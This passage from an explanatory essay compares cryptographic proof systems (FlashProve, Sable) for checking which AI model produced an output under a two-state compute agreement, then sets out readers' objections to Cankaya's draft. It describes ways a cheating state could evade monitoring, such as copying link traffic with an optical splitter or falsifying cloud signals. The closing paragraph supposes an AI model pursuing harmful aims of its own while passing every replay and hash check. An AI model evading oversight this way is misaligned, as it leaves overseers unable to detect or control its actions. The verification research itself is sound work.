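| Cost compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of a proof | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 135 MiB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check it | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads | 19 seconds on one processor core |
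| What it covers | One generated token by default; no check of random sampling | The whole reply, including random sampling |
| Does it hide the weights? | Yes | No |

The two overhead ratios aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is a standard serving program and Sable's is Solberg's own. Both are high, but sampling makes them manageable. At 110 tokens a second, one H100 could prove 300 requests of 1,024 tokens in about 47 minutes, or 3,000 in under eight hours. FlashProve reaches this speed by working on 24 requests at once, and an auditor can usually wait for a batch. A single proof takes 58.8 seconds, according to *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a lower-overhead way to verify AI outputs.

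Sable would be risky for secret models. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak the weights, which the prover would produce in 67 days at 300 a day. He intends the current version for models whose weights are already public and plans to add a zero-knowledge layer.

FlashProve suits the two states' rule better because it hides the weights. Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) reports that Anthropic sees FlashProve as a possible tool for regulators that allow only approved models. But FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens at a time and reveals the model's architecture, and the time it takes to produce a proof might leak information about the weights.

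Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, whereas data centres normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently. FlashProve's integer model picks a different token from the 16-bit model in 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. Even at the lower rate, fewer than one in 1,000 replies of 100 tokens would match at every token if the differences were independent. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 ordinary replies matched the integer model's top choice at every token. A data centre would therefore have to serve the integer version to its customers, or the verifier would have to accept a looser check.

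A proof could also include a simulation of the chip's exact rounding, which Cankaya calls an open problem. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) claims to produce proofs for ordinary floating-point models without changing how companies run them. Its main result is for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds of GPU time. The results for larger models are partial, and part of the argument that the proofs reveal nothing is unfinished.

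The verifier would still have to trust the program that checks the proofs, but could write that program itself. FlashProve comes with two such programs, which agreed on every test proof. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, its formally verified protocol and its running code all match. A mistake in the protocol could cause any program that followed it to give wrong results.

The states could use proofs alongside the room. If the prover corrupted the room and obtained a false verdict, a later proof on the same records might expose it, because the proof doesn't depend on the room's machines. Both methods depend on the tap's hashes, so neither would help if the tap had recorded invented traffic.

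### Readers' objections and Cankaya's replies

Cankaya published the draft online so that specialists could find its mistakes. One reader argues that exact replay is far more demanding than the draft implies, because every library, compiler and custom routine has to behave predictably and any software update could break this. If monitored data centres became slow and expensive as a result, operators would move both legitimate and forbidden work to hardware outside the agreement.

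Cankaya replies that common inference software already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that developers have their own reasons to want identical results. The reader accepts his answer for inference but not for training. Cankaya concedes that the two are very different, and suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until states can verify training. An early agreement would then have weaker evidence about how a developer made a model than about how the model runs.

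Another reader asks whether the scheme would forbid training across several data centres, since the links between them could carry data to an unmonitored site. The reader suggests requiring the data's hashes to match at both ends of a link. Matching hashes would show that the data arrived unchanged, but a simple optical splitter could still copy the data on the way. Cankaya would treat each site separately and take random samples from the links. He expects very large data centres to make such training mostly unnecessary, which is more hopeful than the worst case that Harack and colleagues assume.

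A third reader thinks detailed evidence on every workload is a good long-term goal but too ambitious for now. They would start with signals that cloud companies already collect, and send inspectors wherever those signals suggest a cluster might be training a model. This could begin sooner, and the signals can be uncertain if they lead only to an inspection. But a determined state could falsify them.

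The draft also assumes that any cheater is a government or company that fears being caught. One reader points out that an AI model might pursue harmful aims of its own while both states obey the agreement. Its traffic would match the hashes and pass every replay, and the threat of sanctions might not deter it. The room could reproduce what the model did, but a person or an inspection program would still have to recognise it as harmful.
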